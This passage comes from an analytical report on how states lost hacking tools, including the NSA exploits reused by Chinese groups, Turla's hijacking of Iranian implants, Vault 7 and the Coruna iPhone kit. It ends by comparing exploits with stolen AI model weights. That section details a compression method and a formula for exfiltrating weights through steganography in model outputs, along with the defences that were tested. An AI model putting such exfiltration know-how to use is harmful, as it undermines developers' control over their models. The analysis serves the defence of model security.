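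The recording probably came from a computer that Buckeye controlled or watched. Lechtik and Grossman thought it was most likely made on a Chinese network that the NSA had attacked, where Buckeye could have seen the Americans moving from one machine to the next. Buckeye might also have broken into a foreign computer and noticed another intruder already there. In both cases the NSA would have exposed its exploit by using it, however well it guarded its own copies.

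Rebuilding the exploit took skill, but the researchers estimated that it cost a fraction as much as the original. Buckeye's version was better in some respects. It wrote to the target's memory 3 times, compared with 24 for EternalRomance, though it was slightly more likely to crash the machine.

Buckeye stopped using its other known tools in mid-2017, but someone kept using Bemstour until at least September 2018. The newest sample Symantec found dated from 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the zero-day. Buckeye may have kept Bemstour while replacing everything that investigators had publicly linked to it, or it may have passed Bemstour to an associated group. If it passed the tool on, Buckeye was sharing a captured NSA capability within about two years.

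### The exploit called Jian

Another Chinese group, APT31, had copied a different NSA exploit by 2014. Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, detected the copy and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw on 14 March 2017. Microsoft attributed the exploit to APT31 and evidently did not know that the group had copied it from the NSA.

Itkin and Cohen (2021, *The Story of Jian*), also at Check Point, found the original almost by accident while studying exploits used by Chinese groups. They noticed that this exploit, which they named Jian, collected far more detail about its target's version of Windows than it needed and contained an unusual table of settings for different versions. They searched for other programs with the same table and found two NSA exploits from the Shadow Brokers' dump, codenamed EpMe and EpMo.

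EpMe and Jian exploited the same flaw, which let someone already on a Windows machine take full control of it. Two teams can discover the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen compared details unrelated to the flaw. Both programs opened a window named "h", gave a print job the number 5, and used the same meaningless pair of Asian characters as the name of a printer driver. The exploit still worked when Itkin and Cohen rebuilt it with different values, so these choices were arbitrary, and two programmers would be very unlikely to make the same ones by chance.

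It was harder to show who had copied whom. The compilation dates favour the NSA, whose version existed by 2013, while the core of Jian dates from October 2014. Programmers can falsify such dates, but the researchers had other evidence:

- Every NSA exploit they had examined that needed a window name, going back to 2008, used "h".
- Jian had instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA's version inherited them from code it shared with EpMo, which did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had no apparent reason to write them.
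- APT31's programmers had renumbered some Windows versions and stopped halfway, so that one number had two meanings. They seem to have been afraid of breaking code they didn't fully understand.
- A message left in Jian calls the flaw an "overflow", which it was not.

Itkin and Cohen found no trace of a third party that both sides could have copied, so the direction of copying looks well established, though the route is much less certain. Jian contained settings for 32-bit and 64-bit machines that matched the NSA's two versions, so the researchers concluded that APT31 had the actual files rather than just a recording of traffic. APT31 could have taken them from a Chinese network that the NSA attacked, from a network in another country that both were inside, or from the NSA's own infrastructure. The last would be ordinary theft rather than capture of a tool in use.

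Schneier (2021) points out in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* that the NSA lost the same tool twice, first to the Chinese group and later to whoever supplied the Shadow Brokers. The agency might not have known about the first loss even if it had kept perfect records of its own copies.

APT31 then lost the exploit much as the NSA may have. It used Jian, probably against an American target, and Lockheed Martin's security team caught it. Because defenders caught it, the result was a patch rather than a wave of attacks. Jian is one of the few public cases that show what happened to a stolen tool in the thief's hands. APT31's exclusive use of it lasted less than two and a half years after the October 2014 version.

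### Russian hackers inside an Iranian operation

Spies can also break into the computers other spies work from, which yields far more than a recording of one attack. In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about two implants, Neuron and Nautilus, used by Turla, a hacking group it suspects is based in Russia. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), prepared with the NSA, reported that the implants were very likely Iranian and that their makers almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

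The main evidence came from victims' machines. On some of them, someone had installed the implant from an internet address associated with Iranian hackers, and a Turla server had later connected to it. Controlling the implants required the right cryptographic keys, so Turla must have had them. It probably also had the Iranians' control software.

Turla got the tools by putting its own implants on computers that an Iranian group used for its operations. Turla copied files, logs of the operators' keystrokes, passwords for their servers and lists of their current victims. It also took the code for building new versions of Neuron, so it no longer depended on Iranian servers. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) identifies the Iranian group as APT34, also called OilRig, citing Symantec.

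Turla tried the stolen implants on victims it had already broken into, then used them on new ones. It also opened the Iranians' control panels for a tool named Poison Frog and ordered the infected machines to download Turla's software. It scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses from networks it controlled, looking for Iranian back doors it could use. The version of the advisory published by the NSA (2019) places some of these addresses in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to the advisory, Turla searched in "at least 35" countries. SC Media's *Russian Turla group masqueraded as Iranian hackers* made the much stronger claim that Turla had infiltrated organisations in more than 35 countries. The search also shows that Turla lacked a full list of the back doors.

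The recording of the Iranians' keystrokes and the implants on their own computers suggest that Russia stole the tools, though Iran could have lent them. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, which comes from two governments hostile to both countries. However, Symantec had independently reported one case in June 2019, in which Turla delivered its software through an Iranian control panel. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* called this the first publicly known instance of one state's hackers hijacking a rival's attack infrastructure.

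The theft also confused investigators. For nearly two years after the NCSC's first warning, public reports linked Neuron to a Russian group rather than the Iranians who made it, so someone who found a new copy could easily have blamed the wrong country. A state that lost a tool this way might never recognise its loss from reports of attacks on others.

### The CIA's stolen archive

Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, took the agency's hacking tools. Like Nghia Pho at the NSA, he had worked on the tools himself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* is based on evidence from his trials, so his case is much better documented than the Shadow Brokers'.

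In March 2016, after a dispute with a colleague, managers moved Schulte to another branch. In April he used his administrator privileges to regain control of a project he had left. The agency noticed, warned him and ordered that developers lose their administrator privileges. But Schulte had already secretly opened an administrator session on a server, and it stayed open. On 20 April, when his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his privileges, copy the tool archives from the backups, return the network to its earlier state and delete hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

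On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing the stolen CIA files under the name Vault 7. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks' announcement, ten and a half months after it happened.

The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (October 2017), which is public in heavily redacted form, is harsher than the Pentagon's audit of the NSA. It found that users shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable media, and that it had not separated most of its sensitive cyber weapons from one another. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Because nobody had set up monitoring of user activity, the investigators could say only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The centre also had no plan to limit the damage if its tools became public.

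The network nevertheless met all the CIA's requirements. The inquiry blamed a culture that put building weapons ahead of securing them, and admitted the agency had been slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere in the government. Snowden's leak, one of those breaches, came almost three years before Schulte opened the backups.

Vault 7 did not lead to anything like WannaCry, partly because of what WikiLeaks chose to publish. By October 2017 it had released mostly user guides and training material, with limited source code, while the Shadow Brokers had released ready-to-run programs. Some of the CIA's tools were also designed for operations in which a person had access to the target's network, which made them poorly suited for use in a worm.

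Someone did reuse some of the code. On 21 October 2022 a decoy system run by a Chinese security company caught xdr33, a back door built from the source code of Hive, a CIA program for controlling compromised machines. 360 Netlab's *Heads up! Xdr33, A Variant Of CIA’s HIVE Attack Kit Emerges* explains that the company doubted the CIA was behind it because the changes to the code were not very sophisticated and the attackers had spread it through a flaw that was already public. A Chinese company might have been tempted to blame the CIA, so its doubt is fairly believable. The attackers' identity is unknown. They were using code from a leak that was about five years old, and xdr33's version number suggests that they had already revised it several times.

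### Iranian and Chinese files online

In March 2019 an account named Lab Dookhtegan, meaning "read my lips", began publishing OilRig's files. They included back doors, the server software for controlling them, and documents that named alleged operators. They also included nearly 13,000 stolen usernames and passwords and more than 100 links to web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server. Unit 42's *Behind the Scenes with OilRig* identified victims in 97 organisations across 27 countries.

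Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had followed OilRig since 2016, so it could test whether the files were genuine. Its researchers had earlier failed to unlock one of the group's encrypted web shells. The leak included a sample with its password, and the decrypted program matched one they had described in 2017, a match that would have been hard to forge.

The leaker claimed to have worked on one of the group's campaigns and seemed to have a grudge against Iran's intelligence ministry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian Espionage Group's Hacking Tools Posted on Telegram*. Nobody has confirmed this. A foreign service that had broken into OilRig's computers would have had similar files and a good reason to pose as an unhappy insider. Turla had been inside those computers, and Poison Frog was among the tools in the dump, but no public evidence connects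 Turla with the release. Turla could not have gotten Neuron from the dump, because it was already using that implant by November 2017, before the dump was released.

SecurityWeek's *Source Code of Iran-Linked Hacking Tools Posted Online* reports that the first posts about the tools appeared in late March, but most of the attention came several weeks later. Somebody published the source code of another OilRig tool a few months afterwards.

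The Chinese company i-Soon sold hacking services to China's police, Ministry of State Security and army. On 18 February 2024 an anonymous user posted files from the company on GitHub, a website for sharing code. In *Attributing i-SOON* (2024), Recorded Future judged that i-Soon "almost certainly" spied for government clients and called the leak the most significant of its kind. It also tied i-Soon to three Chinese hacking groups that researchers had been tracking under other names.

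Analysts suspected a disgruntled employee, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data leak reveals inner workings of Chinese state-linked hacking group* (2024), but the leaker's identity and motive remained unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* reports that someone registered an email address in the company's name on 15 January, a month before the files appeared. This suggests some preparation. Tsui's *Massive leak spotlights China’s use of private hackers* (2024) reported that Chinese authorities had opened an investigation.

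The i-Soon files were largely chat messages, marketing material and screenshots. Outsiders learned a great deal from them about who hacked for China and for which clients, but criminals got little that they could run. The case is therefore good evidence that a state's contractors can lose secrets, but only weak evidence about the loss of working tools. An American contractor did lose working tools. In 2025 Peter Williams pleaded guilty to selling exploits from the defence company where he was a manager.

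### Why the known cases give no leak rate

The table compares these losses with the Shadow Brokers' release. The delay is the time from the loss, or its earliest sign, until the public learned of it. The holder may have found out sooner.

| Holder | What it lost | Route | Delay before discovery | Who used it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Exploits and implants for many systems | Unknown | About three years | North Korean and Russian hackers, criminals |
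| NSA | DoublePulsar and the method behind EternalRomance | Probably recorded network traffic | At least three years | Buckeye, perhaps an associated group |
| NSA | EpMe | Capture in use, or a break-in at the NSA | More than six years | APT31, as Jian |
| Iranian group, probably OilRig | Neuron, Nautilus, keys and victim lists | Break-in by Turla | At least a year and a half | Turla |
| CIA | Archive of tools and documents | Insider | Ten and a half months | Unknown makers of xdr33 |
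| OilRig | Back doors, web shells and stolen passwords | Unknown, the leaker claimed to be an insider | Unknown | No known user |
| i-Soon | Chats, marketing material and screenshots | Unknown, analysts suspected an insider | Unknown | No known user |

The list has a selection effect because it includes a loss only if someone published the files, a security company found a copy, or a government disclosed the loss.

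The CIA's own investigators concluded that if Schulte had given the archive to a hostile state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known of the theft. They said the same of most of the data on the agency's operational systems.

Nobody outside the intelligence services has good figures for how many states hold hacking tools or what share of losses become public, and the estimated risk of loss depends heavily on both. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 states held such tools throughout the 12 years from 2014 to 2025, for a total of 240 years of custody. If the public heard about every loss, the table's six losses of tools would mean a yearly risk of 2.5 percent for each state. If it heard about only one in ten, the risk would be 25 percent. If 60 states held tools and every loss became public, the risk would be less than 1 percent.

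The list is also skewed towards countries whose losses are easy to study. Court records, an inspector general's audit and a CIA inquiry document American losses, and Western security companies spend much of their time watching Chinese, Iranian and Russian groups. The absence of a Russian holder from the table is poor evidence that Russian services guard their tools better.

### Secrets that seem to have held

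States keep some of these secrets for a long time. According to Security Affairs' *NSA Equation Group tool was used by Chinese hackers*, the NSA's hackers had been active since at least 2001, 14 years before Kaspersky's report exposed them. Fast16, the 2005 sabotage program, went unexplained for even longer.

The CIA also seems to have kept the most valuable part of its archive from WikiLeaks. Its investigators concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the finished versions of all the centre's tools. The agency had protected that folder better than the rest, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when the folder held newer, more usable ones, which it would probably have published instead if it had them. Stronger protection for one collection may therefore have worked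 even though the network was badly run.

EpMo, an NSA exploit that shared code with EpMe, is another possible success. Itkin and Cohen found no sign that APT31 had it. Microsoft quietly patched the flaw in May 2017, after the Shadow Brokers' dump. Nobody discussed the exploit publicly until 2021, though anyone could have downloaded it during those four years.

These examples have the same weakness as the list of losses. By 2016 a Chinese group had been using EpMe for at least a year, but no outsider had mentioned it, so an NSA official might still have named it as a secret that had been kept. We can say only that no stolen copy of EpMo or the Gold folder has turned up.

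The two Chinese groups also appear to have kept their copies of American tools away from criminals before the dump, though not necessarily away from other hacking groups. Buckeye may have given Bemstour to an associated group. Itkin and Cohen found that several other families of malicious programs, all linked to Chinese groups, were packaged and hidden with the same software APT31 used for Jian, or a close variant of that software. They did not find those groups using Jian itself, but the shared packaging suggests that hackers working for the same state share some of their tools.

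## The Coruna iPhone exploits, 2022 to 2026

In 2025 a kit of iPhone exploits called Coruna reached criminals after at least two other groups had used it for spying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three users in less than a year, but does not name its maker or explain how it passed between users. Press reports and technical clues point to Trenchant, an American contractor that builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, a Trenchant executive, admitted in court to stealing exploits, which he sold to a Russian broker in the same years. Coruna may have been among them, though this is inferred from the timing and the evidence pointing to Trenchant.

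### How the kit broke into a phone

An iPhone isolates web pages from the rest of the phone, so an attacker needs a chain of several exploits, used one after another, to take over the phone through a web page. Coruna contained 23 exploits, enough for five full chains. They worked on versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

An attack began when someone opened a page containing Coruna's code. The code checked that the visitor was using a real iPhone and identified the model and iOS version. It stopped if the visitor was browsing privately or had switched on Lockdown Mode, Apple's strictest security setting. Otherwise it used one exploit against WebKit, the software that displays web pages on an iPhone, and another to bypass the check that Apple's processors make for tampered memory addresses. Further exploits broke out of the browser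 and took control of the kernel, and a loader then installed the implant.

Kaspersky's code analysis, *Coruna*, found that the kit kept its exploits, loaders and implant in separate encrypted packages and downloaded the ones that suited each phone. A new owner could therefore replace the implant without changing the exploits, much as TAO could add an exploit without rewriting DoublePulsar.

### From chosen targets to any visitor

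Google first caught parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using them. Such companies sell phone-hacking software to governments. Google did not name the company or the customer, and called the operations highly targeted.

In the summer of 2025, Google found the same code on many Ukrainian websites, including sites for industrial equipment, online shops and local services. Hackers had broken into the sites and added an invisible element that loaded Coruna from another server. The server sent the exploits only to selected iPhone users in a particular area. Google attributed the campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group it calls UNC6353. Google collected three of the WebKit exploits before the server went offline, and helped Ukraine's computer emergency team clean the sites.

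At the end of the year, Coruna appeared on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to open it on an Apple device. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone that loaded them, regardless of location. Google attributed the attacks to UNC6691, a group in China that was after money. iVerify (2026), an American phone security company, also found Coruna on pornography sites. iVerify called the campaign the first known mass attack on phones in which criminals used tools that a state had probably built.

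The criminals' implant searched the phone's notes for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", decoded QR codes in stored pictures, and could load extra modules for 18 apps, nearly all of them cryptocurrency wallets. Google Threat Intelligence Group would have expected a surveillance company's product to do different things. The implant's log messages were in Chinese, while the comments in the exploits were in native English, so different people probably wrote the two parts. UNC6691 needed a programmer who could write software to rob wallets, but not one who could break into an iPhone.

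The widest campaign also gave investigators the most evidence. On one site the criminals had installed the developers' debug version, which left all the exploits and their internal names readable. Google learned the name Coruna from this version, and collected a few hundred samples and the complete kit. The earlier users had targeted far fewer phones, and Google had recovered only pieces of the kit from their attacks.

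Google's dates show when its researchers noticed each campaign, so the groups may have got the kit in a different order.

### A market for used exploits

Apple fixed the newest of Coruna's WebKit flaws on 22 January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit. The patch was nearly two years old by the time the kit appeared on the Chinese sites. Coruna had probably been more valuable when its developers finished it, because the WebKit flaw was still a zero-day then. Kaspersky found that the kit checked for iOS 17.2, released in December 2023, and inferred that this was the newest version at the time.

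Google thought the kit's movements suggested "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". It gave no prices and identified no sellers, so this explanation is a guess, but it is plausible. An exploit is useless to a spy who wants one official's messages if that official has updated the phone, but a thief who will rob anybody can still use it as long as enough other people haven't updated theirs. Exploits therefore lose more of their value to spies than to thieves as they age, which could explain why the targeting widened. Fifteen days after its Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another on DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain that several groups had also adopted.

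A buyer keeps some of what it gained even after patches. Google's list gives the iOS version that fixed each of 18 exploits, but gives none for the other five, which all defeat the processor's check on memory addresses. Those five are useless without a WebKit exploit to start the chain, but a group that finds a new WebKit flaw might be able to reuse them, or at least their methods. Google warned that several groups now had advanced techniques they could adapt to new flaws.

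### What Peter Williams sold

Williams, a 39-year-old Australian, was a general manager at Trenchant, part of the defence company L3Harris. His thefts ran from April 2022 to August 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). He used his access to the company's secure network to take at least eight exploit components, which Trenchant was supposed to sell only to the US government and select allies.

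Williams sold the tools under written contracts. The buyer paid for each component and promised periodic payments for support, presumably help with using the tools or keeping them working. Williams sent the files through encrypted channels and took payment in cryptocurrency. The contracts were worth up to $4 million. He received $1.3 million and spent more than $715,000 of it on holidays. He kept dealing with the buyer after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts.

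The buyer paid Williams an average of around $160,000 per component. Williams admitted that he had cost his employer, Trenchant, $35 million, about 27 times the total he received. This comparison is rough because the public documents don't show how the $35 million was calculated, and it may include lost sales as well as development costs.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025. On 24 February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, she noted that he acknowledged harming the intelligence communities of both the United States and Australia. The lead prosecutor said that the tools "would have allowed Russia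 to access millions of digital devices", but the prosecutors did not describe any attack that used them.

### Operation Zero and the sanctions

Prosecutors did not name the Russian broker when Williams pleaded guilty. The journalist Kim Zetter identified it later in 2025 as Operation Zero, according to The Hacker News (2026). The US government confirmed this on the day Williams was sentenced, when the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) stated that he had sold his eight exploits to the company for $1.3 million.

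Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company founded in September 2021, about half a year before Williams began stealing. It advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. Its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, also set up a company in Dubai to do business in Asia and the Middle East. The State Department thought he probably did this partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

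OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, lists four people and three companies. They include Zelenyuk and his two companies, his assistant, a former associate with his own exploit business in Dubai and Tashkent, and a suspected member of the Trickbot criminal hacking group. The sanctions freeze any US property they have and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department also used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of trade secrets, for the first time. These measures may have little effect on a broker in Russia that is paid in cryptocurrency, though some foreign suppliers and customers may now avoid it.

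In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Treasury said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name. More generally, SecurityWeek reports that Treasury found the broker had sold exploits to customers in non-NATO countries, who used them for ransomware and other malicious activity. Zelenyuk also tried to sell exploits to foreign intelligence agencies.

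### Does the trail lead back to Trenchant?

The prosecutors announced Williams's sentence a week before Google published its report, and neither of the prosecutors' releases mentions Coruna. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna "at least in part", which is the strongest public statement about its maker. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes the TechCrunch report and takes it to mean that the kit is definitely American, which is more certain than the evidence supports. Both former employees knew about the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously, and Trenchant could have developed part of a kit that somebody else finished.

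iVerify was more cautious. It said it had "some evidence" that Coruna was a leaked US government framework, and that it resembled earlier tools by developers with links to the government. According to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), its co-founder Rocky Cole called American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". Cole also told Wired that this was the first case his company had seen of probable American government tools reaching both adversaries and criminals. EternalBlue had done that in 2017, and iVerify's own announcement compares the two cases, so Coruna can only be a first for phones. iVerify sells protection against attacks of this kind, which gives it a reason to stress how new they are.

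Kaspersky provided better technical evidence, though about a slightly different question. In 2023 the company found spyware on iPhones connected to its own office network, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. Coruna uses two of the same flaws, and when Kaspersky compared the code, it found that Coruna's exploit for them was an updated version of the original. The shared flaws alone would prove little, because their details had been public for years and other researchers had written their own exploits for them.

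The update checked for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in late 2023, even though Apple had fixed both flaws before then. The checks were therefore useless in the old exploit, but they made sense in four other kernel exploits in the kit that shared its source code. The developers had evidently added them for the newer exploits and then rebuilt everything. On 26 March 2026 Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both Triangulation and Coruna.

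This makes it unlikely that somebody assembled Coruna from captured pieces, as Buckeye seems to have done with EternalRomance. Whoever built Coruna had the source code and was still extending it around the end of 2023. Kaspersky did not say who built it. Its finding connects Coruna to an earlier spying campaign, but does not connect either of them to Trenchant.

Even if Trenchant made Coruna, Williams may not have been the one who leaked it. The dates fit, since the kit's last known development and Google's first sighting of it both fall within the period of his thefts. The numbers are harder to match, because he sold eight components and Coruna had 23 exploits. But one component might contain several exploits, or a buyer might have combined his components with exploits from elsewhere. The first sighting may also have been of legal use. If the unnamed surveillance company was Trenchant, its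 customer in February 2025 could have been an allied government that had bought the kit legally, and the kit could have leaked later.

### A slower spread than in 2017

The tools in the Shadow Brokers' dump spread much faster than Coruna. WannaCry came four weeks after the release. About ten months passed between Google's first sighting of Coruna and the campaign against all visitors, and the kit was probably already a year old when Google first saw it.

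A private sale partly explains the difference. The Shadow Brokers gave the files to everyone at once after their auction failed, while someone who pays for an exploit has a reason to keep others from getting it. Unlike EternalBlue, Coruna also could not spread as a worm. It worked only when someone opened a web page hosting it on a phone that had missed the patches.

But secrecy also kept potential victims from learning about the exploits. After the 2017 dump, security companies had the same files as the attackers and could study them immediately. Google published its findings on Coruna 13 months after it first captured part of the kit, and for most of that time it did not have all the exploits. A quiet sale therefore gave the tool to fewer attackers but let them use it for longer before the public learned about it.

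### Did a state lose what it had bought?

If Williams sold Coruna to Operation Zero, and the broker passed it to the Russian group that attacked Ukrainians, the kit's later appearance with Chinese criminals would be the closest known case to a state losing a stolen capability it had bought. Between the summer and the end of 2025, someone in the Russian group might have sold a copy, or an outsider might have taken one from the group's servers. Alternatively, Operation Zero or another broker might have sold the kit to the Chinese group separately.

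The debug version makes it less likely that the criminals copied Coruna from the Ukrainian websites. Google did not report finding that version there, and the server delivered the exploits only to chosen phones. The criminals more likely got it from someone who had the complete kit. Either the Russian group or a broker might have had it, and a broker had a clear financial reason to resell it. If the stolen tools that Treasury says Operation Zero resold included Coruna, a broker is the more likely source.

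If the broker resold the kit, criminals got it from a copy the broker had kept, not because the Russian state lost it. The kit would have reached them even if the Russian group had guarded its own copy perfectly.

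## How model weights differ from exploits

After Apple fixed the newest browser flaw that the Coruna kit used, in January 2024, the kit worked only on phones whose owners had not installed the update. A developer has no comparable way to disable a stolen copy of its model. Weights also differ from exploits in how much a holder reveals by using them, how large they are, what they cost to run and how they lose value. Each difference affects either how likely a state would be to lose a stolen model or how much harm the loss would cause.

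### No patch for a copied model

An exploit depends on a flaw in somebody else's software. Once the vendor releases a patch for that flaw, no copy of the exploit works on machines where the patch is installed. A stolen model runs on the holder's own machines, so its developer can't disable it with an update.

Defenders can therefore fix only what the model attacks. If a criminal gang uses a stolen model to find flaws in Windows, Microsoft can patch each flaw it learns about, but the gang can have the model look for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published weights, potentially without any of the precautions a developer can take before publishing. The thieves would also face none of the legal and commercial pressure on companies to release their models safely.

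Defenders have one advantage because the developer still has the original model and can run it on the same software to find many of the same flaws, perhaps before the thief does. This helps only if vendors write patches quickly and customers install them. It helps much less if the model can guide somebody in making a biological weapon, because vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software updates.

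Developers could make stolen weights useless by encrypting them in advance so that only particular hardware can read them. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and elsewhere, ranks two measures of this kind among the ten most important areas for further work. One would protect weights inside secure sections of ordinary chips while the model runs, and the other is a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module. Both would help against a first theft, but a state that already had a readable copy would have to build its own protection for it.

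The lack of a patch has little effect on whether a state would lose a stolen model, but it means the loss would do more harm, and for longer.

### What a target can capture

Using an exploit can expose it to others, which is probably how Buckeye was able to rebuild one of the NSA's. A model can run without leaving its holder's server, so if a state's hackers used a stolen model to write exploits, a target might capture the exploits but would learn little about the weights. A state could therefore use a stolen model heavily without the risk of exposing it that the NSA took each time it used EternalBlue.

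A model's answers reveal something about it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research that recovered a model's exact final layer, a small part of a large model, just by sending it queries. Distillation copies more of what the model can do, though not all of it, and can be done on a very large scale. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba.

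Both methods require access to the model, and a state that wanted to keep a stolen model secret could deny outsiders that access. Weights are therefore much less likely than exploits to be captured while in use. Intruders and disloyal staff could still steal them, and such thefts caused some of the worst known losses of hacking tools.

### Size and compression

The Shadow Brokers' release of April 2017 was nearly 300 megabytes. Brown and colleagues use an example model, based roughly on GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. That comes to 3.6 terabytes, about 12,000 times the size of the release. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying the release would take less than three seconds, and copying the model would take eight hours. At a hundredth of that speed, which a thief might choose to avoid attention, the release would take four minutes and the model 33 days.

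A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work well immediately. Brown and colleagues saw that a thief doesn't, because the thief can repair the model after stealing it.

The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. It then repeats this on the remaining error, up to four times. The thief sends out only the lists and the number of the pattern chosen for each group. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model for a while to recover the performance lost in compression.

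The researchers tried this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba and tested them with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Qwen2-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, scored 56.5 percent before compression. At 1.15 bits per weight, it scored 54.9 percent after retraining on a billion tokens, compared with seven trillion in its original training. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At 0.58 bits per weight, the score fell to 48.4 percent. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

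The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at 1.52 bits per weight, and even at about 3 bits it reached only 65.5, no better than an existing compression method. However, the researchers retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the smaller model, so a thief who retrained it on more might recover more of the lost score.

Their most alarming figure is a possible 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The researchers based this figure only on how close the compressed weights were to the originals, and they lacked the computing resources to fully test how well the compressed model answered questions. If larger models really are easier to compress, frontier models may be easier still, but the results for the two Qwen models don't show that trend.

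Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft would take if the intruder had to hide the data in a model's ordinary answers to customers. They divided the compressed size by the amount of data that could be hidden each day:

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

Here T is the time in days, M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits that an average user receives each day, N is the number of accounts that the thief controls and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assumed 200,000 accounts, a tenth of each answer and 32-fold compression. With those values, the formula gives these times:

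| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same text and image, and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

Compression by a factor of 32 leaves half a bit per weight. This is slightly less than the 0.58 bits at which Qwen2-1.5B lost eight points in the researchers' tests. The times in the right-hand column are therefore for a damaged model, unless large models compress better than small ones.

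The benefit of compression also depends on how closely the defender is watching. The researchers assumed a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day. At that rate, a thief who received text and images would have an 89 percent chance of stealing even the uncompressed model unnoticed. If the chance of detection were 5 percent per day, the thief would almost certainly fail without compression but succeed 83 percent of the time with it. The calculation leaves out the chance that a busier thief attracts more attention or that somebody notices the compression running on the server.

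For a second theft, the most important assumption is that the model has about 100 million daily users, among whom the thief's accounts could go unnoticed. A spy agency running a stolen model for its own staff would have far less traffic, so an intruder would find it harder to hide the transfer. The agency could also limit outgoing data without upsetting customers.

Size offers far less protection against insiders, whom Brown and colleagues leave out of their calculation. A portable hard drive can hold the uncompressed model's 3.6 terabytes, and a model compressed 32-fold would take up 113 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The US government accused Harold Martin of taking about 50 terabytes from the NSA, enough for 13 copies of the uncompressed model. But the CIA's investigators saw the size of the "Gold folder", several terabytes, as one reason to believe WikiLeaks never got it. Size makes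 a second loss through a network less likely, but it would probably not stop an employee who carried out a drive without being searched.

The researchers also tested defences. Extra training made the weights only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Repeatedly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, worked better against an unprepared thief, but the researchers found a way to undo much of the rearrangement. They preferred a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. If a criminal gang obtained a marked model, the developer could identify which of its own servers the model was first stolen from, but not who had the copy stolen from them later. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the billion used to restore the compressed model, and the researchers didn't test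 deliberate removal.

### Running cost and ageing

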